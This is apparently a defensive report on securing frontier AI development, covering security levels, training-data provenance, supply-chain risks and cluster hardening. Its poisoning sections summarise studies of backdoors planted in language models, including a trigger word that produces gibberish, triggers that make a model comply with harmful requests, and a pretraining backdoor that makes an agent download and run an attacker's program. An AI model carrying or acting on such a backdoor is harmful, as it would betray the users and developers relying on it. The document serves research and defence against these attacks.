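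RAND's own experts disagreed about the top levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, which lends some support to the second view. These cases show that such defences can fail, but not how many other attempts they stopped. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. For the first four levels, it asks for a system that can "likely" stop the matching attackers, but for SL5 it asks only for one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

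A developer can also benefit without reaching the highest security level. If SL4 works as intended, it stops most of the operations that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year. The state would then have to use one of its few top-priority operations for the theft, and might prefer another target.

Slowing research is at least as contentious, and the experts disagreed most about measures that would hamper productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting more researchers use the weights through software that makes copying difficult.

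Protecting ideas would probably slow research more than protecting weights, because a company can't protect ideas without limiting who talks to whom. With weights, it can put them behind a guarded interface and let staff talk freely about most other things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two security levels for ideas to include isolated work areas and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

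None of these works measures the slowdown. A laboratory whose research slowed by a tenth would fall about five weeks behind a previously equal rival each year. Managers might accept that to prevent a theft that would erase a one-year lead, but not if they thought the theft was unlikely or the lead was only a month or two. A laboratory could estimate the slowdown by having one team work under the proposed restrictions for a few months and comparing its output with that of similar teams.

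Preparing now and switching later, as the Task Force proposes, would postpone most of this cost but leave the laboratory less protected until the switch. Switching would not undo earlier thefts, and an attacker who sees the preparations has a reason to act early. The laboratory would need to decide in advance what result or warning should start the six months, and to apply the strictest controls it can already operate to the model it expects to need SL5.

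## Securing training data and third-party software

Even the isolated network in the SL5 draft has to take in data and software from outside. Developers train on web pages that strangers wrote, run code that volunteers maintain and often start experiments from another organisation's model. Someone who can alter any of these doesn't need to break into the cluster, because a developer will bring the altered material in. Altered chips can arrive the same way, though they need different checks.

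### Recording and fixing the data

Securing training data starts with a record of where each dataset came from, or its provenance. A purchased dataset may need only one entry, giving the supplier, the date, the licence and the person who accepted it. Web text needs an entry for every document, with its address and download date. The record should also show which version of which program later converted, filtered or rewrote the text. Guo and Tomlinson want this chain of custody to run from a dataset's arrival to its influence on the model's weights. They want software to log it automatically, because data and models change too often for occasional audits to keep up.

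Some datasets are only lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the pages themselves, so the content can change after the list is published. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and choose what later users would download.

A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, deals with this problem. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a hash made with a modern method. If a dataset's publisher gives a hash for each page, users can reject pages that have changed, although many will have changed for innocent reasons.

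A developer should hash every file on arrival and keep the hashes in a list called a manifest. Hashing the manifest then gives one short value for the whole dataset. The manifest should be stored on a system where people who can edit the data cannot change it, since an intruder could otherwise replace a file and its hash together. NIST's supercomputer overlay treats regular checks of an entire storage system as impractical, but training software needs to check only the files it reads. The nine trillion tokens the Olmo team collected would take up about 36 terabytes at four bytes per token. A machine hashing one gigabyte a second would finish in ten hours.

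Hashes protect data only from the moment someone calculates them. A page that an attacker poisoned last year has a perfectly valid hash.

### Holding new data back

New data should therefore wait in a staging area, a separate store that training machines cannot read. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a strict version, which requires physical separation between the staging area and internal systems, and no way to transfer data without screening it. Automated tools examine everything a model might take in, including code, configuration files and images, and quarantine whatever looks suspicious or causes an error. A person then clears or rejects the quarantined material. If there is too much to read, reviewers may take a sample large enough to show whether the tools are working.

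For web text, people will normally review only a sample. Even if the tools flagged just one token in a thousand, the Olmo collection would leave nine billion tokens to read. Staging also causes delay, which matters little for a web crawl that a team refreshes every few months but is a bigger problem for models that train continuously on streaming data.

Attackers may also target the screening tools. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write inputs to mislead language models that review code. A model that reviews data should therefore not be able to release it.

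### How few documents a backdoor needs

Earlier poisoning studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an implausible amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint test of this assumption by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

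They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest used more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double their usual amount of text, and ran every setup three times, for 72 models in all.

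Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured the effect by comparing perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, with and without the trigger on 300 test passages. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

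With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. This took about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data included 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

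The evidence is strong for the pretraining attack the team tested, but that attack is simple, and the gibberish it produces is only a nuisance. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safety rules. The team also measured the gibberish backdoor before any fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

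Commercial models are also larger, and developers may train them on more text for their size. Olmo 3's training used at least 150 tokens per weight, more than seven times the ratio in the main experiment. Applying the 250-document figure to such a model is an extrapolation.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers a greater obstacle than the number required. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances that text posted in public comment sections would get in. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They replaced real comments with test text in stored copies of these pages, then ran the copies through the software that prepared Olmo 3's web data. About 72 per cent of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent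 of those passed the filters.

Together these figures give a 0.13 per cent chance of success per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated posting. The number of pages needed may be higher, because a stored page doesn't show all of a site's defences against spam.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

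Developers release a model only after fine-tuning it, so a backdoor that fine-tuning removes does little harm. Studies published in 2026 disagree about how often fine-tuning removes backdoors.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result, a backdoor planted in pretraining data that made an agent download and run an attacker's program. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands.

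When 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The smallest model did so on 13.1 per cent. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model did so on only 10.5 per cent. Standard tests did not detect the poisoning, because poisoned and clean models scored almost the same.

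The attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 for the rare trigger, still ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed, the success rate fell to 1.4 per cent in a single run, a much weaker effect. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the higher success rate in larger models shows that they learned more from the same poison. It does not show what would happen if the amount of clean data grew as well.

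In other studies, later training removed most of the effect. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor. Their largest poisoned model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred that company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to less than three, and had a greater effect in large models than in small ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated a backdoor planted at an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

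The way an attacker writes the poisoned documents may explain part of the disagreement. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the folder-name trigger, documents that imitated conversations succeeded on only 3.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 92.7 per cent for documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. The team suspects that clean fine-tuning overwrites a habit of answering more easily than a fact the model has learned. Nobody has published a test of this on a model of commercial size, and until someone does, developers should not rely on fine-tuning to make up for poor control of their data.

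### What filters catch

Prose of this kind is also harder to filter than an odd-looking transcript. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean mathematics examples. Most set-ups found none of the poisoned examples, which were on topic and contained nothing harmful or garbled to flag.

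A filter for datasets of images and captions did better. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that the filter suppressed a variety of attacks across 19 test configurations, but describes it as a useful defence rather than a guarantee. The filter also removed harmless material from datasets that contained no poisoned data.

An imperfect filter is worth running, even though reliable detection is still unsolved, as Thiergart and colleagues concede. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly everything because so little poison is enough, but in the gibberish experiment the attack worked with 250 documents and not with 100. A filter that caught 90 per cent would have defeated the 250-document attack, and an attacker who knew about the filter would have needed to plant ten times as many documents. A filter doesn't provide this protection if it misses a whole style of poison, as seems to have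 happened with the mathematics examples.

Provenance can help when nothing in the text itself looks suspicious. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find later additions. The developer also loses some good text this way, since useful explanations often appear in public discussions.

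### Controlling changes and tracing checkpoints

Approved data should be read-only. Corrections should go into a new version with its own manifest, and the old version should stay available for comparison. The programs that filter and mix the data need the same control, because someone who can loosen a filter can change what the model trains on without editing the data.

Fine-tuning data should also have two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve any sensitive action. A few poisoned examples can have a large effect. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that poisoning 90 of 4,500 training examples of refusals (2 per cent) was enough for the attack to succeed on more than 90 per cent of prompts with the trigger. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.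 If the developer records who wrote each example, it can remove everything from one contributor.

The last task is to tie each checkpoint to the data and code that produced it. When the training software saves a checkpoint, it can also save a small record containing:

- the hashes of the checkpoint, the previous checkpoint and the data manifest;
- the position reached in the data;
- the version of the code and its settings.

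The system signs this record with a key that researchers cannot read. Before resuming after a crash, the software can confirm that nobody has altered the checkpoint. If a data supplier later reports a break-in, the developer can find every model that used the supplier's data.

The record shows that a document went into a model, but not what effect it had. Repairing the model may also be much harder than tracing the poisoned data. Developers usually shuffle their data, so poisoned documents from one source can be spread throughout a training run, and every recent checkpoint may have been trained on some of them. The developer may then have to start training over.

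### Model files that can run code

Researchers also download finished models, and opening some of these files can run an attacker's program. Python, the main programming language of AI research, has a built-in format called pickle for saving almost any object. *Beyond F1* (2026) notes that Python's documentation warns that loading an untrusted pickle file can run arbitrary code.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order. Some instructions create numbers or lists. Others import a named function and call it with values from the file. Complicated objects need this flexibility, but it also lets an attacker name a function that runs operating-system commands. The attacker's code starts while the file is loading and has the same permissions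 as the person who opened it, which may include access to unreleased weights. Servers that accept pickled data over a network have a similar weakness.

The pickle format remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular model repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3 per cent), including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a count of 2.1 billion monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models in March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier.

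The simplest defence is to use a format that holds only data, such as Safetensors or GGUF, so the loading program has no instructions to carry out. This protects the computer from the file, apart from any bugs in the loading program, but it does not make the model trustworthy. Hu and colleagues' agents would be just as dangerous in Safetensors format. Some models also come with separate Python files, and running those brings back the original risk.

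If a model is available only as a pickle file, a restricted loader can refuse every function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has this option. Restricted loaders also reject some legitimate models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

Scanners, which inspect a file's instructions without running them, are the most widely deployed protection, but their results need checking. In Qin and colleagues' tests, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, including all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. Another 685 pickle files in the survey had no valid scan result. Scanners can also miss an attack if they unpack a file differently from the program that will load it.

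DITTO, the team's own scanner, caught all 92 malicious files in its test set and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless ones. The team also assembled the test set, and attackers had not yet had a chance to adapt to the tool. Even at that error rate, if one file in a thousand were malicious, the scanner would raise about seven false alarms for every malicious file.

A safer routine is to open each pickle file once, on an isolated machine with no secrets and no network connection, convert it to a data-only format, and give researchers the converted copy. This takes some work for each model, and unusual models may not convert cleanly.

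### What a signature proves

Model signing lets a user check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher calculates a hash of the files and signs it with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. The signature should cover the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights, because changing any of them can alter the model's behaviour.

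Checking a model file's signature would reveal whether someone had swapped the file on a download site. It would not show whether the publisher's training data were clean, so a poisoned model can pass the check. The check can also miss a swapped file if an attacker has stolen the publisher's signing key, or if the user accepts any valid signature without confirming whose it is.

### Software from strangers

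Training code relies on packages of reusable software, and installing one can bring in dozens of others that it depends on. Guo and Tomlinson recount that in December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch through a malicious dependency called torchtriton. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned legitimate code repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing software, to reach people who used AI applications.

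Attackers can compromise an existing package or publish a new one under a misleading name. For example, if a company has a private package, an attacker may put one with the same name on a public site, and a badly configured installer might choose the public copy. Four controls reduce these risks, but each slows some part of research.

Pinning dependencies means listing the exact version of every package a project uses, preferably with its hash. A malicious new release then has no effect until someone updates the list. Researchers have to update it to get new features, and two projects may need versions that conflict. Old versions also have known flaws, and Guo and Tomlinson cite evidence that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack on it has fallen sharply since 2018. A team could approve urgent security fixes the same day but wait a week or two before adopting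 routine releases, which gives others time to notice a malicious one.

An internal mirror is the company's own store of approved packages. If the cluster can install only from the mirror, lookalike packages on public sites can't reach it, and the machines need no internet connection to install software. But researchers have to wait for packages to be approved. If approval takes days, they may paste a package's code into their own projects, where nobody will track it or fix its flaws, so the team that runs the mirror should measure how long people wait.

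Many software packages arrive as compiled files, and reading the source code doesn't prove that a compiled file came from it. Reproducible builds make this possible to check, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. A company can build a package on two separate systems and compare the hashes, so an attacker would have to compromise both to go undetected. Engineers first have to remove timestamps and other differences between builds. This can be slow for large accelerator libraries, so researchers may have to wait longer for new versions of their tools. Some suppliers don't release their source code, so companies can't check those packages this way.

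The same comparison rarely works for training a model. On a second run, chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and the run could cost millions of dollars. Developers therefore have to rely on signed checkpoint records.

A signed build record lists the source code, dependencies and commands that produced a piece of software. The build system creates and signs the record, and the cluster blocks software without one. Once this is automatic, it takes researchers little time, but they can no longer compile a program on a laptop and run it on the cluster. An intruder who controls the build system can sign false records, which is a good reason to reproduce the most important builds elsewhere.

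Thiergart and colleagues reserve the strictest rules for weight enclaves, isolated zones that hold the weights and only the systems that must read them. All code must be tested and signed before it enters an enclave, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models can try unreviewed code on confined machines. The rules would still be a heavy burden for people who fine-tune models or study their internal workings, because their draft places that work inside the enclaves, where correcting a small mistake could require another round of testing and signing.

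### What the engineer has to know

Engineers doing this work need experience with large data pipelines, Python packaging, build systems and managing signing keys. They also need to know enough machine learning to judge whether a poisoning result applies to their own models and which files researchers need to open. Much of the job is negotiating with researchers, who will soon get exceptions to any control that stops their experiments for a week.

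A manager or auditor can test this work in three ways. They can pick a checkpoint at random and ask for the data and code that produced it. They can place a harmless document that breaks a screening rule in the staging area and see whether it reaches the training store. They can ask a researcher to try installing an unapproved package on the cluster. The work is unfinished if the team can't produce the records within a day, if the document reaches the training store, or if the package installs.

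## Securing the training cluster

Approved data and software reach the accelerators as part of a training job. Suppose a researcher wants to test a new training recipe on 256 accelerators, starting from an unreleased checkpoint. She edits the code on a laptop, logs in to the cluster, asks a colleague to review the change, packs the program into a container and submits it to a scheduler. The scheduler finds free machines, and the job fetches its data and checkpoint from storage. The accelerators exchange gradients over the fabric and write new checkpoints. An attacker can interfere at every step, and most of the controls slow the work somewhat.

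### Login and code review

The researcher's account usually has far more access than this job needs, so anyone who steals it may be able to read every project's checkpoints. A second login factor stops a thief who has only her password, but it doesn't stop malicious software on her laptop from using the connection after she has logged in.

Guo and colleagues would require a researcher to repeat the second authentication factor when switching to another identity, such as an administrator's. They also want administrators to use a separate account for ordinary jobs and to reach the management zone by a different path from the one users take. An attacker who steals a researcher's session then has no direct route to the machines that run the cluster.

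Following these rules takes users a few seconds a day. Automatic logout can waste much more time if it kills a running program, so Guo and colleagues suggest teaching users to use tools that keep programs running after logout.

The usual weakness in code review is that one person can change what a job does with the weights without anyone else checking the change. A second reader can catch this, but an hour's wait for review, which hardly matters before a run of several weeks, is too long before a ten-minute experiment. Developers can require review for the shared code that loads data and writes checkpoints, and for all code in their most important runs. The job must then use exactly the version that the reviewer approved, because any extra code it downloads when it starts will not have been reviewed.

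### Separate zones for experiments and flagship runs

A developer needs at least two zones, because the rules for important runs would severely hamper ordinary research. In the experiment zone, researchers run unreviewed code and work interactively. The flagship zone is for the few long runs that produce the developer's main models. It accepts only reviewed code from a short list of people, and nobody logs in to its machines during normal work. Each zone should have its own storage, credentials and part of the network fabric. Separate schedulers are also preferable, because an attacker who controlled a shared one could start programs in both zones.

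Separation reduces usable capacity, since idle chips in one zone can't help with work in the other. If it left 5 per cent of a 1,024-chip cluster idle, the loss would be about $2,500 a day at the Olmo team's price of $2 per chip-hour. Operators can recover some of this capacity by moving machines between zones. This is easier if machines load their operating system over the network, because a restart then replaces it with a clean copy. The restart doesn't clean the firmware, however.

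The researcher in the example is a hard case because she needs an unreleased checkpoint in the experiment zone. A second person should approve each copy of a checkpoint into that zone. Many experiments could use a smaller model instead. If every team receives the best model, the zones still protect the flagship run from tampering but do little to prevent theft of the model.

### Containers and signatures

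A container holds a program and the libraries it needs, so it runs the same way on every machine. Researchers often build containers by hand from files they find online, and sometimes leave passwords inside. Anyone with write access to the container store can also move a version label from one container to another. A job set to run the version labeled "latest" may therefore run something its author has never seen.

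In the flagship zone, a build system should make the container from the approved code and sign the container's hash. An admission rule then checks each job before it starts and rejects any container without a valid signature from the company's own build system. The rule should identify the container by its hash, not its label. Of the two common schedulers, Kubernetes has a built-in stage for such checks, while Slurm operators usually have to add the check to the program that launches containers on each machine.

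Signing a container does little to protect a job if the container then runs a script from the researcher's home directory, as containers in AI research often do. Flagship jobs should therefore keep all their code inside the signed container and use attached storage only for data. Even a one-line correction then requires a new build, which may take several minutes, and each machine has to fetch the new container. Sending a 10-gigabyte container to 128 machines moves 1.28 terabytes, though machines that keep the unchanged parts fetch only the rest.

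Operators must also decide whether jobs can start while the signature check is down. Allowing them to start would give an attacker a reason to break the check. Blocking them could keep a crashed run from restarting, leaving 1,024 chips idle at about $2,050 an hour. Running the check on several machines to reduce outages is cheap by comparison.

### Submitting the job

Slurm keeps a queue of jobs and assigns machines to each job as they become free. Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines and restarts any container that fails. Guo and Tomlinson describe Slurm as widely used in AI clusters that resemble supercomputers, and Kubernetes as increasingly common in virtualised ones. Either scheduler can start a program on any machine it manages, so an attacker who controls it effectively controls the cluster.

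Slurm and Kubernetes clusters typically have different weaknesses. Many Slurm clusters authenticate messages with one secret key stored on every machine, so an attacker with administrator rights on one machine can read the key and submit requests as any user. Kubernetes gives each machine its own credentials, but users can use a job description to request administrator rights on the host machine or access to its files, and a carelessly configured cluster will grant them.

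The controls deny jobs administrator rights, limit who can use each queue and refuse requests for the host's files. Guo and colleagues also propose letting users log in only to the machines the scheduler has assigned to them. These checks take very little time compared with a job that runs for hours. The main burden is handling exceptions, for example for engineers who need deeper access to find out why a job is slow.

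### The attacks on Ray clusters

If a job running under Slurm or Kubernetes starts its own scheduler, that scheduler needs to be secured too. One example is Ray, an open-source program maintained by Anyscale that runs Python programs across many machines. Its dashboard accepts programs over the network and runs them, and for years it did so without authenticating the sender.

In November 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, Ray's lack of a login. It argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray was meant to run any code it received and that its security boundary lay outside the cluster, so users had to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. Anyscale also worried that a built-in login would give users "the facade of security", but promised to add one later as an extra layer.

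In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had already used the flaw to compromise hundreds of clusters, with the earliest sign of an attack dating from September 2023. The attackers mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The clusters contained database passwords, private login keys and access tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face, and many ran with administrator rights. Oligo showed that attackers could have stolen or altered models, but it did not document any case of this.

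The scale is uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers, while *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), from the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 315 affected hosts that month. The gap may be partly because one visible host can give access to a cluster of many machines.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), another Oligo report, described a second wave of attacks in 2025. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling to run their software on every machine in a cluster and to spread to other clusters. The report gives the number of exposed Ray servers as more than 200,000 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and an exposed server is not necessarily compromised. The figures still suggest that exposure had grown a great deal since 2024.

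The attackers kept processor use to about 60 per cent and hid their accelerator use from Ray's monitoring. Operators should therefore measure accelerator load and power use with tools outside the framework that runs the jobs.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026), in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, later attributed this second campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that went on to plant malicious code in software projects, including the AI package LiteLLM. They found shared servers and file paths, but could not tell whether the same people or close collaborators were behind older activity that they also linked to the group.

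Anyscale's position was coherent, since a program that can already submit jobs gains nothing from another way to run code. But despite its warning, installation guides made the dashboard listen on every network connection. Oligo found this even in Ray's official Kubernetes guide. The dispute also hid the problem from users, because many scanning tools ignored disputed flaws. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws, still marks this one as disputed but rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. Guo and colleagues similarly advise supercomputer operators to subscribe to their suppliers' security notices, because general alerts may miss specialised software.

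Ray added token authentication in version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, but users have to turn it on. A security firm registered the insecure default as a new vulnerability, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the body that manages such entries had the new entry withdrawn, partly because it conflicted with the existing one. Token authentication was still optional in August 2026, although Anyscale was working to make it the default, according to Saglam's *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026).

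Saglam was responding to a different Ray flaw, which affected developers' computers. A malicious web page could get past Ray's check on browser requests and run commands on a laptop running Ray. Version 2.52.0 fixed this flaw too. On 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. The flaw weakens the idea of a trusted network, because developers' laptops that run Ray also open web pages written by strangers.

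Operators should turn on Ray's token authentication, including on development machines, and keep its dashboard off the internet. Bishop Fox (2023), a security firm that had reported some of the original flaws, recommends isolated networks that users enter through a single guarded machine. Saglam notes that every machine inside Ray's boundary is in effect authorised to submit work, so the boundary should contain as few machines as the job allows. Anyscale offers a tool that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports, though it can't account for how each network is set up. These measures shouldn't noticeably slow training, since the checks apply to requests for work and not to the calculations.

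### What a container does not contain

After the scheduler places a job, a container is supposed to isolate it from the rest of the machine. This boundary is weak because all containers on a machine share the same operating system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. Guo and Tomlinson call this a breakout attack and warn that it can expose the host machine and other users' memory.

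Accelerators make it harder to isolate a container from its host. A container can't normally see the host's hardware, so software on the host, typically running with administrator rights, has to give it access to the chips and their drivers. If that software accepts settings from the container without checking them, a malicious container may be able to use those rights. Requiring signatures reduces the danger by limiting who can supply containers, but a signed container can still have a flaw that an attacker exploits after it starts.

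For valuable jobs, the safest arrangement is to give each job whole machines, so that a program that escapes can't reach another job on the same machine. This wastes accelerators when a job needs only part of a machine. With eight accelerators per machine, our researcher's job needs 256 and fills 32 machines with none left idle, but a colleague's job that needs only one would leave seven unused.

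Virtual machines are a stronger boundary because each has its own operating system. They can also have flaws, and they need careful tuning to give programs fast access to the chips and fabric. They make most sense where unrelated users share hardware. Guo and Tomlinson note that some operators divide a single accelerator among several users, and cite research in which an attack on a GPU's memory badly reduced a model's accuracy. At a minimum, the operator should clear an accelerator's memory before giving it to the next user, as Guo and colleagues require.

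Flaws in drivers and container software need prompt fixes, even during long training runs. Guo and Tomlinson describe recovery methods that recompute only the work lost when a machine fails, without returning to the last checkpoint. An operator with such a system and some spare machines could update a cluster a few machines at a time. The accelerator software would have to work with mixed versions during the update, so the operator should test this beforehand.

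### Credentials for storage

The job now needs permission to read its data and starting checkpoint. Putting a permanent storage key in the job's settings is easy, but a thief who steals the key can keep using it from elsewhere after the operator has cleaned the machines. Oligo found many such secrets on the compromised Ray clusters.

A short-lived identity belongs to a particular job on a particular machine. It works as follows:

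1. The machine proves which machine it is, usually with a key that it alone holds.
2. An identity service confirms with the scheduler that the job is running there.
3. The service issues a signed certificate that names the job and expires after, say, an hour.
4. The storage system checks the signature, the expiry time and the job's permissions before it releases a file.
5. Software on the machine renews the certificate until the job ends.

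A thief who copies the certificate can use it for at most an hour. An intruder who stays on the machine can keep renewing it, so its permissions must also be narrow. The researcher's job might be allowed to read only one dataset and one checkpoint, and to write only to one new folder.

The storage system can check a certificate once and then allow a long transfer, so the effect on training speed should be small. Reliability is a bigger concern, because jobs lose access to storage if the identity service stays down until their certificates expire. If machines renew one-hour certificates after 30 minutes, the operator has at least half an hour to repair the service. A longer lifetime allows more time for repairs, but also gives a thief more time to use a stolen certificate.

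### Traffic that bypasses the operating system

Once training starts, the accelerators exchange gradients by remote direct memory access (RDMA). On an ordinary network, the receiving machine's operating system handles each message before passing it to a program, so a firewall on the machine can inspect it.

With RDMA, the receiving program sets aside an area of memory, and its network card issues a key for that area. The sender's card transmits data with the key, and the receiver's card writes the data directly into that memory, which is often on the accelerator. The operating system helps set up the connection but doesn't handle the transfers, so they are fast but bypass host firewalls and most monitoring software. The key is short and normally crosses the network unencrypted, so it can't be the main defence against a hostile machine.

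The operator can partition the fabric so that only machines in the same group can exchange data. On InfiniBand, a network type common in AI clusters, each packet carries a partition number, and network cards reject packets from other partitions. Switches can check the number too, which helps if an attacker has tampered with a machine's card. On Ethernet, virtual networks and switch rules do a similar job. The checks run in hardware, so they should barely slow training. Operators have to update the partitions as machines change zones, and an attacker who controls the software that assigns them can remove the separation.

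Many clusters also have a second, faster network inside each rack, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and partitions on the network between racks don't apply to it. If each rack belongs to only one zone, operators don't have to keep two sets of partitions consistent.

Partitions don't hide data from someone who taps a cable or controls a switch, but encryption can. Ethernet can encrypt the traffic on each cable separately, which protects against taps. Every switch still decrypts the data and encrypts it again, so a compromised switch can read it. Some network cards can encrypt data from one machine to another, which also protects it from the switches. InfiniBand clusters have generally relied on partitions rather than encryption.

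Guo and colleagues suggest using private networks instead of internal encryption for now, but think that better hardware and software may make encryption practical. An operator can measure how much encryption slows a job by running it for a few hours with and without encryption. On 1,024 chips, a 3 per cent slowdown would waste as much computing as leaving about 31 chips idle. That loss may be acceptable in a shared building, but it is harder to justify in a locked room where one company controls every switch.

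Neither method stops a compromised machine inside the job from sending false gradients to the others, because that machine belongs to the right partition and holds the right encryption keys. Traffic counters on network cards and switches can reveal that a machine is communicating outside its job, but they can't show whether the gradients it sends are false.

### Writing checkpoints

The usual weakness in checkpoint storage is that its administrators, or anyone who takes over their accounts, can copy the files. Encrypting the disks doesn't prevent this, because the storage system decrypts the files for anyone with permission to read them. The training job should encrypt each checkpoint before sending it, with keys that the storage administrators can't obtain.

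The training job encrypts each checkpoint with a different random key. A separate key service then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves the service. The job stores the encrypted key beside the checkpoint and erases the readable one. To open the file later, another job must request the decrypted key from the key service, which checks the job's identity and records the request. A thief would need access to both the storage system and the key service, so different people should run them.

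Encrypting checkpoints need not slow training much. Training state often takes about 12 bytes per weight, so a full checkpoint of a model the size of Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, would occupy about 384 gigabytes. If 128 machines split it evenly, each would encrypt three gigabytes. At one gigabyte a second, a modest rate for a modern processor, that would take three seconds, possibly while training continued.

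Losing the master key is a greater danger, because it would make every checkpoint unreadable. The developer needs a protected backup of the key, which two people must open together, and should regularly practise using it to restore a checkpoint. The developer can also delete an old checkpoint by destroying its key, which makes all the encrypted copies useless, including any that the developer has forgotten.

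A job should also be unable to damage earlier checkpoints. Many AI data centres use object storage, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as supporting two basic operations, storing an object and fetching it. The operator can let a running job store new checkpoints but not fetch other projects' files. The storage system should also keep the old version when a job reuses a name, since an intruder could otherwise overwrite earlier checkpoints. Old versions take up space, so the operator has to set a date for deleting them.

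Encrypted storage doesn't protect the readable weights in a running job's memory, so the developer still needs limits on outbound data.

### Renting or owning the cluster

Developers can apply most of these controls on machines they own or rent, but the two arrangements leave them with different blind spots.

| Question | Rented cluster | Owned cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Who else uses it? | Other customers may share the storage, fabric or even an accelerator | Nobody, if the developer keeps it for itself |
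| Who controls the hosts? | Usually the provider's administrators | The developer's own staff and contractors |
| Who partitions the fabric? | The provider, and the customer may be unable to inspect the settings | The developer, which can test them |
| Who holds the checkpoint keys? | The customer can keep them outside the provider's storage | The developer has to run or buy a key service |
| Who updates the lower layers? | Usually the provider, on its own timetable | The developer, around its own training runs |
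| How hard is it to add a separate zone? | The customer can rent one for a few weeks | The developer must buy more machines or divide the ones it has |

Some providers rent out whole servers without installing their own software on them. This keeps other customers off the machine during the rental, but gives each customer deep access to the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such access makes attacks on start-up firmware feasible. The next customer therefore depends on the provider to check the machine between rentals. NIST's supercomputer overlay doesn't settle these problems, since Guo and colleagues say that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay.

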